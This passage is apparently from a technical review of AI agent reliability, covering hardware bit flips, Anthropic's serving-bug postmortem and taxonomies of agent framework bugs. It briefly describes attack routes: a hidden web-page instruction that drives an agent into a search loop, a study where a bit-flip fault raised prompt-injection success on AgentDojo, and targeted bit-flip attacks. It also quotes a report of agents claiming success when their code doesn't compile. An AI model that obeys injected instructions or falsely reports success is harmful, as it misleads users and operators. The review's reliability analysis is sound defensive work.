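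The longer-term remedies for accidents and attacks differ. For the retry problem, the developers can make the scaffolding wait longer between attempts and give up sooner, and the tool's owner can add capacity. These changes are likely to last because the scaffolding won't adapt to get around them. Adding capacity works less well against an attacker, who may be able to send more calls easily, and a per-client limit fails if the attacker can pose as many clients.

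The distribution of calls can suggest the cause, but not reliably. Retries come from known agents and repeat earlier requests, while an attack may bring unfamiliar clients or requests. But a hidden instruction in a web page could tell one of the company's own agents to repeat a search thousands of times. The calls would then come from a known agent with valid credentials and look like an ordinary loop. The trigger would be malicious, but the missing limit on repeated calls would be an accidental weakness. A catalogue that allows only one value for intent would leave out one of these, probably the missing limit, which is the part the company can fix.

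### Separate duties in European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, deals with accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, is listed as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Providers must, where appropriate, address attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err.

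The split classifies failures by intent first, but both paragraphs apply to the same system at once, so a provider can know its duties without knowing what will cause a future failure. A provider of a high-risk agent with long-term memory would need measures against outdated notes under the fourth paragraph and against planted notes under the fifth.

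## Hardware faults and failures of the model-serving service

A flipped bit in a model's memory can be an accident or an attack. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists radiation, voltage noise and ageing parts as causes of accidental flips. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tool calls and final outputs by deliberately flipping chosen bits in the model's stored numbers. Because accidental flips can cause hallucinations, anyone who sees only the output may blame the model for a fault in the chip.

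### How long a hardware fault lasts

Engineers divide hardware faults by duration. A permanent fault, such as a burnt-out power supply, lasts until someone repairs or replaces the part. A transient fault happens once and goes away, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit. An intermittent fault comes and goes because the part has a lasting defect that causes errors only under some conditions. For instance, a processor might miscalculate only when hot, then pass every test once a technician has taken it out of service and it has cooled.

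A transient fault, such as a cosmic ray strike, can cause a lasting error. If the strike changes one of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), the server will use the wrong weight for every request until somebody reloads the model.

Many hardware faults raise an error. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), on which many providers run their models, report faults under numbered codes, and *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) matches the codes to repairs. Code 48 reports a two-bit memory error and requires a GPU reset. Code 79 means that the host machine can no longer reach the GPU and must be rebooted or repaired. Other codes can appear even when the GPU is healthy. Code 13 usually comes from a program that tried to use memory outside its bounds, and code 43 results from a software fault.

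Providers split large models across several GPUs, so losing one can disrupt the others. *FailSafe* (2025) describes the problem of continuing on seven GPUs instead of eight, when the work no longer divides evenly.

Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because the processor returns a wrong value without reporting an error, and the program carries on with it. Error-correcting memory offers limited protection. It can typically repair one flipped bit in a stored word and detect two, but if the arithmetic unit produces a wrong sum, the memory stores it without detecting the mistake.

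Meta (2025) reports a silent corruption rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. At that rate, if defects are independent, a server with eight devices has about a 0.8% chance of containing a defective one. Meta gives no method or time period for the figure, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

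Counts from training are a little more concrete. *Silent data corruption*, a reference page, records six corruptions in a Meta training run that used about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days. That is one per 144,000 GPU-days, or one every 49 years for an eight-GPU server. But engineers can count only the corruptions they notice. A sudden jump in the model's measured error can suggest one during training, but a service that answers customers usually has no correct answer to compare with.

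### One flipped bit, two outcomes

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number $e$, and seven fraction bits that encode a whole number $f$. For ordinary values, the stored number is

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{128}\right)$$

A weight of 0.5 has $s = 0$, $e = 126$ and $f = 0$. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead makes $f = 1$, and the weight becomes 0.50390625, a change of less than 1%.

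If a hardware fault makes a weight huge, that weight dominates every sum that includes it. Later steps may produce infinities or "not a number" values, and the output usually becomes obvious nonsense. A small change to a weight often has no noticeable effect, because it is added to thousands of other terms. But a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing scores, and if two candidates are nearly tied, a small change can reverse their order. In a tool call, that could turn a payment of 1,500 into one of 1,800. A format check would not catch the error, because the call would still be valid.

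Experiments support the idea that the bit's position matters. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three open models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by no more than about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning and 5 on maths and coding. But on one test of yes-or-no questions, a model scored 62.8% when the top exponent bit flipped and at least 80.5% when any other bit did. Those tests used float16, which has fewer exponent bits than bfloat16, so the same flip would turn 0.5 into only 32,768. Huang and colleagues also compared four kinds of number format, and bfloat16 recovered worst.

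The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at each of a series of points in the answer to one maths problem. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most points but dropped by up to 10% at two, probably because the rest of the answer relied on a number or logical step in those tokens. Corrupted weights, which the model went on using, also did more damage to long outputs than one-off miscalculations did. When the fault occurred while the model was reading the prompt of a coding task, average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% after a miscalculation and to 38.2% after a change to a weight.

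A single flipped bit is the simplest form of data corruption but probably not the typical one. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of a GPU's logic gates that took over three million simulator hours. Some faults turned a value into zero, infinity or "not a number", and single-bit flips were a minority of the remaining corruptions.

### From a faulty weight to an agent's action

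An agent acts on a corrupted output, reads the result, and calls the model again. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) followed simulated faults through this loop. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen model weight and left them flipped until the run ended. They compared over 4,300 such runs with over 2,400 clean ones, on 218 tasks from three benchmarks: HomeBench, which tests commands for smart homes; AgentDojo, which tests tool use amid hidden hostile instructions; and Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model takes harmful actions in invented workplace scenarios.

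The average effects on task success were small and inconsistent. On AgentDojo, two models completed slightly fewer tasks with faults (56.0% to 52.3%, and 32.0% to 28.4%), but a third completed more (51.0% to 57.0%). Random damage probably didn't improve the third model, so differences of this size may be mostly noise. Small effects would also be expected because, if the weights were in a 16-bit format, two random flips would include the top exponent bit only one time in eight.

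Some runs did fail conspicuously. In a "token storm", the model repeats one token until it reaches its output limit. This happened in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty AgentDojo runs, depending on the model. No agent recovered, because the benchmark ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. Agents recovered from some malformed tool calls. They detected that an intended change hadn't happened, or compared the failed call with the tool's specification, and then tried again.

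The malformed-call figures are hard to interpret, however. Rubey and colleagues report a rate of 61.4% for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, but describe it in one place as a share of runs and in another as a share of tool calls. It can hardly be a share of runs. If 61.4% of runs had malformed calls and 25.9% of those recovered, the model would have completed at most 54.5% of its tasks, but they report 57.0%. They also give no malformed-call rate for runs without faults, so some of the malformed calls may be unrelated to the faults.

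In Rubey and colleagues' tests, faulty runs of the main model produced 38% more output on average across the benchmarks. The increase seems to come mainly from runaway failures, although they attribute it to recovery. Runs with token storms account for 96% of the extra tokens, and on AgentDojo no agent recovered from a storm.

Faults are most likely to escape notice when the agent's output stays fluent. Rubey and colleagues give examples of agents misreading a number, updating a transaction without justification, and escalating a problem to the wrong place. In each case the action had a valid form. Rubey and colleagues do not count such cases, so it is still unknown how often a hardware fault causes a plausible but wrong action.

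They also took one fault that had made an agent obey a hidden hostile instruction and replayed it across all of AgentDojo. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 31% to 43% overall and from 57% to 92% on the tasks set in Slack, while ordinary task success barely changed. This shows that a random bit flip can weaken an agent's defences, but they chose this fault because it had already caused such a failure, so the result doesn't show how often that happens. Averaged over random faults, attack success hardly changed.

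Some of the runs that Rubey and colleagues simulated would have ended early in a real service. They use two-bit flips because common error-correcting memory cannot repair them. But such memory can often detect these errors, which Nvidia's code 48 reports, and a detected error would normally stop the model. Their results therefore apply best to corruption that escapes detection. No public record seems to link a real defective chip to a particular action by a deployed agent.

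### Incidents in a large serving service

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classifies all 156 high-severity incidents in a large model-serving service between April and June 2025, showing how large a part hardware plays in the failures that operators notice. In this scheme, the inference engine is the software that loads the weights and runs requests, and a node is one machine in the cluster.

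| Class | Incidents | Share | Main contents, as shares of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Misconfigured deployment templates 26%, bad nodes 19%, failed communication between nodes 18% |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Wrong or missing request headers 81%, invalid outputs 19% |
| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts 40%, exhausted resources 29%, crashes 12% |
| Operational | 6 | 4% | Problems during rollouts 33%, the rest spread over alerts, error codes and routing |

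The classes group incidents by the part of the service where the trouble arose rather than by the kind of fault, so "infrastructure" covers more than hardware. Wrong settings are the largest group in the class. Bad nodes account for about 6 of the 31 infrastructure incidents, or 4% of incidents across all classes, and some of those may have had software causes.

Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each. To test the labels, Ranganathan and colleagues relabelled 31 incidents drawn at random and got a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). A sample of that size would contain only one or two operational incidents, so it provides very little evidence about how reliably this smallest class was labelled. When an incident had several causes, the rule was to choose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. This makes agreement easier, but the class can then depend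 on how the engineer who wrote the summary ordered the sentences.

Nearly half of the incidents (75) needed no action beyond monitoring. Engineers resolved 44 with a hotfix (an urgent change to code or settings), 15 by adding capacity, 14 by restarting nodes and moving their work, 7 by rerouting traffic, and 1 by deleting a deployment. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded the first action that worked, so these counts don't show which action works best. Hotfixes took longest because engineers had to validate them.

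The clearest sign of improvement is a drop in requests that timed out. The model sometimes finished its answer after the customer had already received an error. The engineers began sending output as the model produced it and limited how much work could queue up. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. There was no comparison group, and Ranganathan and colleagues chose this customer as an illustration, though they say that others improved similarly.

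Hardware faults may be more common than the small number of bad nodes suggests. If a service quickly moves work off a dead machine, the fault may never become a high-severity incident. Silent corruption may not become an incident at all, since the server counts a request as successful even when it returns a wrong answer.

### Three bugs that made Claude worse

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms the decline and attributes it to three bugs in the model-serving service. The bugs were in routing, settings and compiled code, not in the models' weights. The company says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

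The first was a routing bug. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for longer inputs, up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the number affected, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Routing was also "sticky", so once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

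The second bug corrupted the models' output after Anthropic deployed a wrong setting on 25 August to its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, but only for customers who used Anthropic's own service.

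The compiler bug had the longest history. The TPU servers choose each token by comparing probabilities across several chips. The model calculated those probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some of the operations to a more precise 32-bit format. Different operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the best token dropped out. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary.

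It had been masking a second defect in the fast, approximate method the code used to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results. In dependable-computing terms, the fault was dormant until the repair activated it. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. In September, Anthropic rolled the change back and switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

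To an outside observer, the compiler bug would have looked very much like an intermittent hardware fault, although no chip had failed. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed with unrelated operations and with whether debugging tools were on. An investigator can't tell from erratic behaviour alone whether to suspect hardware or software.

Anthropic's tests before deployment missed all three bugs. The company blames noisy evaluations, and says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which helps users but also hides faults from a test that scores only the final answer. Some rough numbers show how little a test might register. Suppose that a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, but only 70% on a wrong server. (Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were.) If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong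 server, the expected score falls by 0.08 percentage points. The standard error of the test is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points, so the fall would be invisible. Even at 16% misrouting, the expected fall of 1.6 points would be hard to tell from chance. A test on a separate copy of the service might not pass through the faulty routing at all, and Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

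The diagnosis also took longer because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody immediately connected the rise in complaints on 29 August with an ordinary load-balancing change.

An agent that makes many model calls is more likely to encounter a rare fault than a person who asks one question. If each call independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, a run of 50 calls has about a 33% chance of including at least one bad call. With sticky routing, the calls are not independent, and the bad ones are concentrated in fewer runs. Still, while the routing bug was active, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

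This incident is hard to classify. The heading of Anthropic's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the symptom. Under the rules of Ranganathan and colleagues, the routing bug would probably count as operational, the wrong setting as model configuration and the compiler bug as an inference-engine failure. For a developer whose agent depended on Claude, all three were one external fault. The agent worked less well, although neither its code nor the model's name had changed. Anyone using a taxonomy with a category for model mistakes but none for the serving service would record the wrong cause for all three faults.

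### Why bug reports rarely mention a chip

Taxonomies built from public code repositories have almost no categories for hardware faults, mainly because an agent's developer usually can't see them. The Nvidia codes go to whoever runs the GPUs, while the developer receives a timeout, a general server error or an odd answer. Of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, 74% produced HTTP 500, an error code that means only that something went wrong on the server.

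The sampling method also filters out hardware faults. Shah and colleagues drew their sample from closed issues and merged code changes, which suit faults that programmers fix by editing code. Replacing a failing GPU leaves no such change in the agent's repository. If the developer responds to the failure by adding a retry, the repository will record the fault as a missing retry, with no record of the GPU failure.

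Research habits may have contributed. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) called hardware reliability generally well studied and argued that AI research should focus on software, especially the learning algorithms. However, they listed the effect of hardware errors on AI software as an open problem. Researchers had injected such errors into classification models by then and had done the same with language models by 2023, but Rubey and colleagues describe their 2026 work as the first systematic study of such errors in agents.

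*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) describes a "failure stack" with 11 layers. The bottom layers are hardware, power, system software and AI frameworks. Models and data come next, followed by applications, execution, monitoring and learning. The top layer covers an agent's reasoning, goals and coordination with other agents. The stack includes hardware by design, whether or not anyone has reported a hardware failure in an agent.

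The evidence for the stack is uneven. Engineers have known about overheating, wear and flipped bits for decades, but Lin and Zhang name no hospital, date or source for their examples of how these faults affect AI systems, such as GPU memory corruption that silently distorts the analysis of MRI scans. Their examples illustrate a category of failure without showing how often it occurs. There is better evidence that a memory error can spread upwards to an agent's decisions, because Rubey and colleagues produced this effect in simulation. Their results also suggest that most random faults in a weight cause no task failure.

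The layers are also less distinct than the numbering suggests. The routing bug in Claude fits the execution layer, which includes load balancing. The compiler bug could go under system software or AI frameworks, and the wrong setting has no obvious layer. Lin and Zhang list "silent failure" under monitoring, although silent data corruption begins in the hardware. An investigator who used the stack would at least think to ask the provider about its chips, but would need the provider's records to get an answer.

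## Software bugs in agents and agent frameworks

Software bugs are much better documented in public than chip failures. When a developer fixes a bug in an open-source project, the project usually keeps the bug report, the discussion and the corrected code. Four studies of agent software from 2026 used such records. They disagree about which faults are most common, largely because they count different things.

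### Bugs, model mistakes and wrong settings

A bug is a defect in code. In an agent system, the code might belong to the scaffolding, the framework underneath it or one of the tools. When the code works properly, a failure is a model mistake if the model chose a bad action, and a configuration error if somebody gave the code a wrong value or left one out. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, similarly distinguish bugs in a framework from bugs in the applications built on it, and both from failures in which the code runs as intended but the agent misses its goal.

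Some bugs in the sample look at first like other kinds of failure, such as model mistakes. In SmolAgents, Hugging Face's agent framework, a built-in prompt told a manager agent to pass work to its team through an argument called "request", but the code expected an argument called "task", so the manager couldn't delegate. A trace would show the model calling a function with the wrong argument. This was a software bug because the model had followed its instructions and the prompt is part of the scaffolding.

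Users can also mistake a bug for an error in their own settings. One LangChain user set an option that should have moved work onto a graphics processor, but the framework silently ignored it. CrewAI, another framework, returned an authentication error to a user who had turned on its planning feature with models that weren't OpenAI's. CrewAI had called an OpenAI model to do the planning without telling the user, and that call needed an OpenAI key. Adding a key would have removed the error, so the problem could look like a missing credential, but Zhang and colleagues classify it as a documentation fault because the documentation didn't mention the key.

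Making a failure go away by changing a setting doesn't show that the setting was wrong. Of the 273 bugs that Zhang and colleagues could analyse for triggers, 251 depended at least partly on how the user had configured a component, such as which model the agent used. Most of those settings were probably legitimate, since user misuse accounts for under 3% of root causes in the full sample.

The hardest case involves Microsoft's framework AutoGen, which sent several system messages to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model responded only to the last one, and the maintainers fixed this by merging the messages. Zhang and colleagues count it as a framework fault, which is reasonable because a framework that supports a model has to send input the model can use. But AutoGen's maintainers can't edit Gemini, so when the two are incompatible, the fix will nearly always be made in the framework, and a study of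 fixes will record a framework bug.

### Where the faults were in 40 projects

Shah and colleagues cover the widest range of software. They sorted a sample of 385 faults into 34 types, which they grouped into 14 categories and then into four dimensions. Frameworks accounted for 234 of the faults and applications for only 37, so the results mostly describe the software that agents are built on.

| Dimension | Faults | Categories |
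|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the model 48, agent lifecycle and state 38 |
| Context and memory | 67 | Input interpretation 59, memory management 8 |
| Tooling, integration and actuation | 62 | Resource interaction 21, external access 19, tool invocation 11, coordination of parallel work 6, execution monitoring 5 |
| System infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Dependencies and environment 72, failure handling 47, platform compatibility 15, user interface 13, documentation 8 |

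These counts add up to 370, so the breakdown omits 15 of the 385 faults. The percentages for symptoms are based on 352 cases and those for root causes on 361. These gaps are too small to change the general picture. For example, the largest root cause accounts for 28.0% of the 361 cases and would account for 26.2% of all 385.

One fault in reasoning and control came from agno, an agent framework. Its code for streaming, or receiving a reply in pieces as the model writes it, didn't match how the model provider's interface behaved. As a result, agents ran tools redundantly. Repeating a payment would be worse than repeating a search, which only wastes a little time.

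The context and memory example is an ordinary bug that crashed the program. A method in the Haystack framework returned `None`, Python's value for "nothing", to code that expected a tuple, a fixed group of values. In the tooling dimension, MetaGPT, a framework for teams of agents, produced incoherent output because it didn't coordinate parallel streams of text.

In one infrastructure bug, AutoGen's containers (packages that bundle a program with its environment) gave file-not-found errors on Apple's newer Macs. The containers were set up for x86 processors, which these Macs don't have, so the error message could mislead developers into looking for a missing file.

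### Schema mismatch and dependency drift

The most common root causes in the sample of Shah and colleagues were data schema mismatches (101 cases, 28.0%) and dependency drift (79 cases, 21.9%). State management complexity accounted for 51 cases, model interface instability for 42, and failures to pass errors on properly for 29. None of the other seven causes reached 5% of cases.

A schema describes the form that data should take, such as which fields it has and whether each holds text or a number. A mismatch occurs when two components assume different forms. If a model writes an amount as "1,500.00" and a payment tool accepts only plain numbers, the tool may reject the call or misread the amount. Agents have many places where this can happen, because models produce loosely structured text and most programs need strictly structured input. The category also includes bugs that don't depend on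 model output, such as a reported one in which MindsDB, a data platform, mishandled missing values during data processing. The 28.0% therefore doesn't measure how often model output breaks a program.

Dependency drift occurs when the packages a project uses change on their own schedules. A project that nobody has edited can stop working because one of its packages has removed a function. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the LlamaIndex framework alone released more than 140 versions in 2024. Developers can pin dependencies by specifying the exact version of each package, but this postpones useful fixes along with harmful changes, and it does not protect against a remote service changing its interface.

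It is often unclear whether a case counts as drift. Shah and colleagues illustrate the category with CrewAI, which failed to install on Windows because it required uvloop, a package that doesn't support Windows. Their description of this case doesn't mention anything changing over time. They classify an AutoGen failure as model interface instability, although it looks very much like drift, since it began when an update to OpenAI's client software dropped support for a parameter called `request_timeout`.

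Drift, model interface instability and external API instability (an API is the interface through which one program calls another) all mainly involve changes in outside software. Together they account for 133 of the 361 cases (37%), so under this broader definition, changes in outside software are a more common cause than schema mismatch.

### Association rules as a diagnostic aid

A developer usually sees a symptom first and has to work back to the cause. To help with this, Shah and colleagues looked for association rules, which are statements of the form "faults with property $X$ often also have property $Y$". Two numbers describe a rule:

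$$\text{support}(X \to Y) = \frac{n(X \text{ and } Y)}{N} \qquad \text{confidence}(X \to Y) = \frac{n(X \text{ and } Y)}{n(X)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of faults in the sample. Support measures how often $X$ and $Y$ occur together, and confidence measures how often $Y$ holds when $X$ does. The table gives the five symptom-to-root-cause rules with the highest confidence. The last column gives the root cause's share of all cases, for comparison.

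| Symptom | Root cause | Cases | Confidence | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation errors | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 | 0.93 | 22% |
| Build errors | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 22% |
| Agent behaviour anomalies | State management complexity | 12 of 24 | 0.50 | 14% |
| Errors in interaction with the model | Model interface instability | 10 of 22 | 0.45 | 12% |
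| Unhandled exceptions | Error propagation failures | 19 of 45 | 0.42 | 8% |

A developer whose installation fails should check package versions first. Behaviour anomalies, such as repeated steps or forgotten context, are harder to diagnose. State management is a good place to start, because it is 3.5 times as common among these cases as in the whole sample, but it caused only half of them. With only 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion is about 31% to 69%.

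Some of the rules are less informative than their confidence suggests. "Unhandled exceptions" and "error propagation failures" mean nearly the same thing, and an installation error in a dependency can have few causes outside dependencies. The most common symptom, data and validation errors (80 cases), doesn't appear in the table. The fifth rule has a confidence of 0.42, so no single root cause, including schema mismatch, can account for more than 33 of those cases.

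The direction of a rule also matters. Shah and colleagues report that 42% of errors in executing an agent's steps (11 of 26) appeared as runtime errors. But a developer who assumed that a runtime error came from this type of fault would usually be wrong, because only 11 of the 68 runtime errors (16%) did.

Islam and colleagues found similar links between symptoms and components in a different sample. The bug was in the planning component in 67% of cases where an agent looped endlessly, and in the memory component in 53% of cases where an agent forgot the conversation. However, both symptoms were rare, and the percentages seem to be based on about 9 and 15 posts, respectively.

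They also built an agent that reads a bug report and labels it. On posts from Hugging Face's forums, the agent matched 39% of the human labels when given only the title and question, and 59% when also given the replies that contained the solution. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a newer model would probably do better, but the gap suggests that people often need to know the fix before they can name the cause.

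### What practitioners found missing

Shah and colleagues surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated the relevance of each of the 34 fault types from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.97. Each type received a 4 or 5 from a majority of respondents, except defects in how the user interface displays information, which 46% rated that highly. Average ratings differed little across the four dimensions, from 3.93 for infrastructure to 4.04 for tooling, even though infrastructure had two and a half times as many faults as tooling. People tend to agree that items on a ready-made list are relevant, and a relevance rating doesn't show how often someone has encountered a fault.

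In written comments, one respondent described workflows that wait forever for human approval because the code never triggers the next step. Others had seen agents keep working after finishing the task, calling services until they hit a rate limit. Several wanted a better view of the steps between the request and the result, and some asked for more on coordination between agents.

Another respondent said that many failures involve output that looks correct but is logically wrong, as when an agent reports success although its code doesn't compile. Shah and colleagues treat this as a possible refinement of their taxonomy. A taxonomy of bugs can reasonably leave out failures that come only from the model's bad reasoning, since those aren't bugs. If the scaffolding passed on the agent's report without checking the compiler's result, that failure would still belong in the taxonomy.

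### Bugs in frameworks and bugs in finished agents

Zhang and colleagues studied only frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They began with closed issues labeled "bug" that had a linked code change, took a random sample of the many from LangChain, and checked 501 issues by hand. They kept the 409 whose code change fixed a bug in the framework's core. Two annotators worked independently in batches. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.68 in the first round, 0.96 in the second and above 0.89 after that.

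Ordinary programming faults caused 212 of the 409 bugs (52%), most often because the code didn't handle a particular case. For instance, AutoGen didn't support PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, so it gave PowerShell code the wrong file extension and then did not run it. Faults specific to agents caused 88 bugs (22%), documentation 51 (12%), and dependencies or the environment 47 (11%).

The model layer, the part of a framework that communicates with the model, had the most bugs, a quarter of the total. Only 47% of its fixes came with a test, compared with 66% for the part that coordinates agents, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers test the model layer too little. They may be right, but its rate is close to the average of 51% for everything except documentation, and well above the 31% for infrastructure.

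They also checked whether 35 of the bugs occurred in the other frameworks, and found matches for 16 (46%), sometimes by adapting the original code until it triggered the bug elsewhere. They chose many of the 35 because they involved features that frameworks share, so the rate is probably lower for bugs in general. Even so, a team that uses one framework can learn from another's list of fixed bugs.

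Islam and colleagues studied people who build agents with such frameworks, and excluded the framework makers' own repositories. They labelled 1,268 posts and code snippets from Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face's forums. Their broad definition of "bug" includes wrong settings and requests that a model cannot fulfil, such as asking a chat model for an image.

Logic bugs were the most common type, making up 23% of cases on Stack Overflow and 30% on GitHub. The two sites differed more on root causes. Incorrect control flow, where a program takes the wrong branch or runs steps in the wrong order, accounted for 14% of cases on Stack Overflow but 34% on GitHub. A proposed explanation for several such differences is that people ask questions on Stack Overflow while they are still setting an agent up, whereas GitHub's records come from existing projects. The most common faults in a study can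 therefore depend on the stage at which developers report them.

### Faults in Model Context Protocol servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools through a host, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the agent runs, such as a code editor. It contains one client for each server, and each server is a separate program that offers tools, data and reusable prompts. When a client and server connect, they establish which protocol version to use and which features each supports. The client then requests a list of tools. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

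The messages follow a strict format called JSON-RPC. A server running on the same machine as the host usually sends them through standard output, where programs also print ordinary text. If the server prints a log line there, it can break the connection, because the host tries to read the line as a protocol message.

In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 3,282 bug reports from 279 suitable repositories with MCP servers. They grouped the reports by topic, selected 407 that concerned the protocol, and excluded 24 of these whose cause or authenticity they couldn't establish. The remaining 383 received 419 labels, since some described more than one fault. About 32% of the labels concern the link between the server and its tools, 29% the link between server and host, 27% the server's own environment, 7% documentation, and 5% general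 programming.

The taxonomy classifies faults by where someone introduced them or would mainly fix them. This helps identify who is responsible, but it separates similar faults. Dependency problems, for example, appear under the server (49), the tools (8) and the host (11). They total 68, or 16% of all labels, so a reader who checks only one of these categories would underestimate how common they are.

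### Where the categories match

The four studies differ in unit and method as well as in results.

| Study | Unit | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults in 40 projects, mostly frameworks | Sample in proportion to project type, with categories derived from the reports | 42% of classified faults are in infrastructure |
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks | Manual check of each issue and its fix | 52% are ordinary programming faults |
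| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and code snippets from people building agents | Keyword search, then labels for type, cause and effect | Logic bugs are the largest type |
| Taraghi and colleagues | 419 labels from issues in MCP servers | Grouping by topic, then manual labelling | 88% of labels concern the server's environment or its links to tools and hosts |

Their categories often describe the same problem at different points in the chain from fault to failure.

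| Problem | Shah and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Islam and colleagues | Taraghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incompatible package | Fault type and root cause | Root cause | Root cause, usually of an "API bug" | Fault under server, tool or host |
| Failed import of a module | Symptom (build error) | Symptom (initialisation failure) | Bug type (reference bug) | Fault (server dependency) |
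| Model output that the parser can't read | Fault type (input interpretation) | Root cause (model response incompatibility) | Bug type (parsing bug) | Fault on the host side |
| Wrong or missing log entries | Fault type (execution monitoring) | Symptom (incomplete or incorrect trace) | No close match | Fault (server or host logging) |
| Outdated documentation | Fault type and root cause | Root cause | No close match | Fault |

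Counts of "import errors" can't be meaningfully added across the studies, because some count them as symptoms and others as bug types. A similar mismatch affects comparisons within the studies. Zhang and colleagues report that import errors account for 7.3% of their bugs, compared with 3.5% in Xue and colleagues' 2025 study of older frameworks, and infer that dependency and setup problems have become more common. But Xue and colleagues mainly treated import errors as a root cause of crashes, while Zhang and colleagues treat them as a symptom, so some of the increase may come from the change in classification.

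The studies agree fairly well on the share of faults that involve dependencies. Package and environment problems make up 19% of the faults that Shah and colleagues classified and 11% of those that Zhang and colleagues classified. Package conflicts and missing requirements cause 13% to 14% of the cases that Islam and colleagues collected, and the share for MCP servers is 16%. This range is narrow for four samples with different rules.

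The two studies disagree on how often data formats cause bugs. Shah and colleagues find that schema mismatch is the leading cause, at 28%, while Islam and colleagues attribute only 2.2% of Stack Overflow cases to data format errors. Both studies were published in the same year, so agents can't have changed enough to explain the gap. More likely, one category covers almost any mismatch in the form of data and the other covers very few.

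### Whether agent bugs are fundamentally different

Problems with dependencies and input interpretation, which developers of ordinary software know well, account for 131 of the 370 faults (35%) that Shah and colleagues classified in agentic systems. One of the input faults was that Langflow, a tool for building agents, couldn't download projects whose filenames contained Cyrillic letters. These counts make it hard to accept without qualification their claim that failures in agentic systems "differ fundamentally from those in traditional software systems".

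Each study offers some way to estimate how many of its bugs are special to agents or language models.

| Study | What counts as special | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Faults in reasoning and control | 23% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Their "agent-specific" root causes | 22% |
| Islam and colleagues | Five bug types that they call unique to agentic systems | 20% on Stack Overflow, 14% on GitHub |
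| Taraghi and colleagues | Topics about MCP, language models or agents, among all 3,282 bug reports | 23% |

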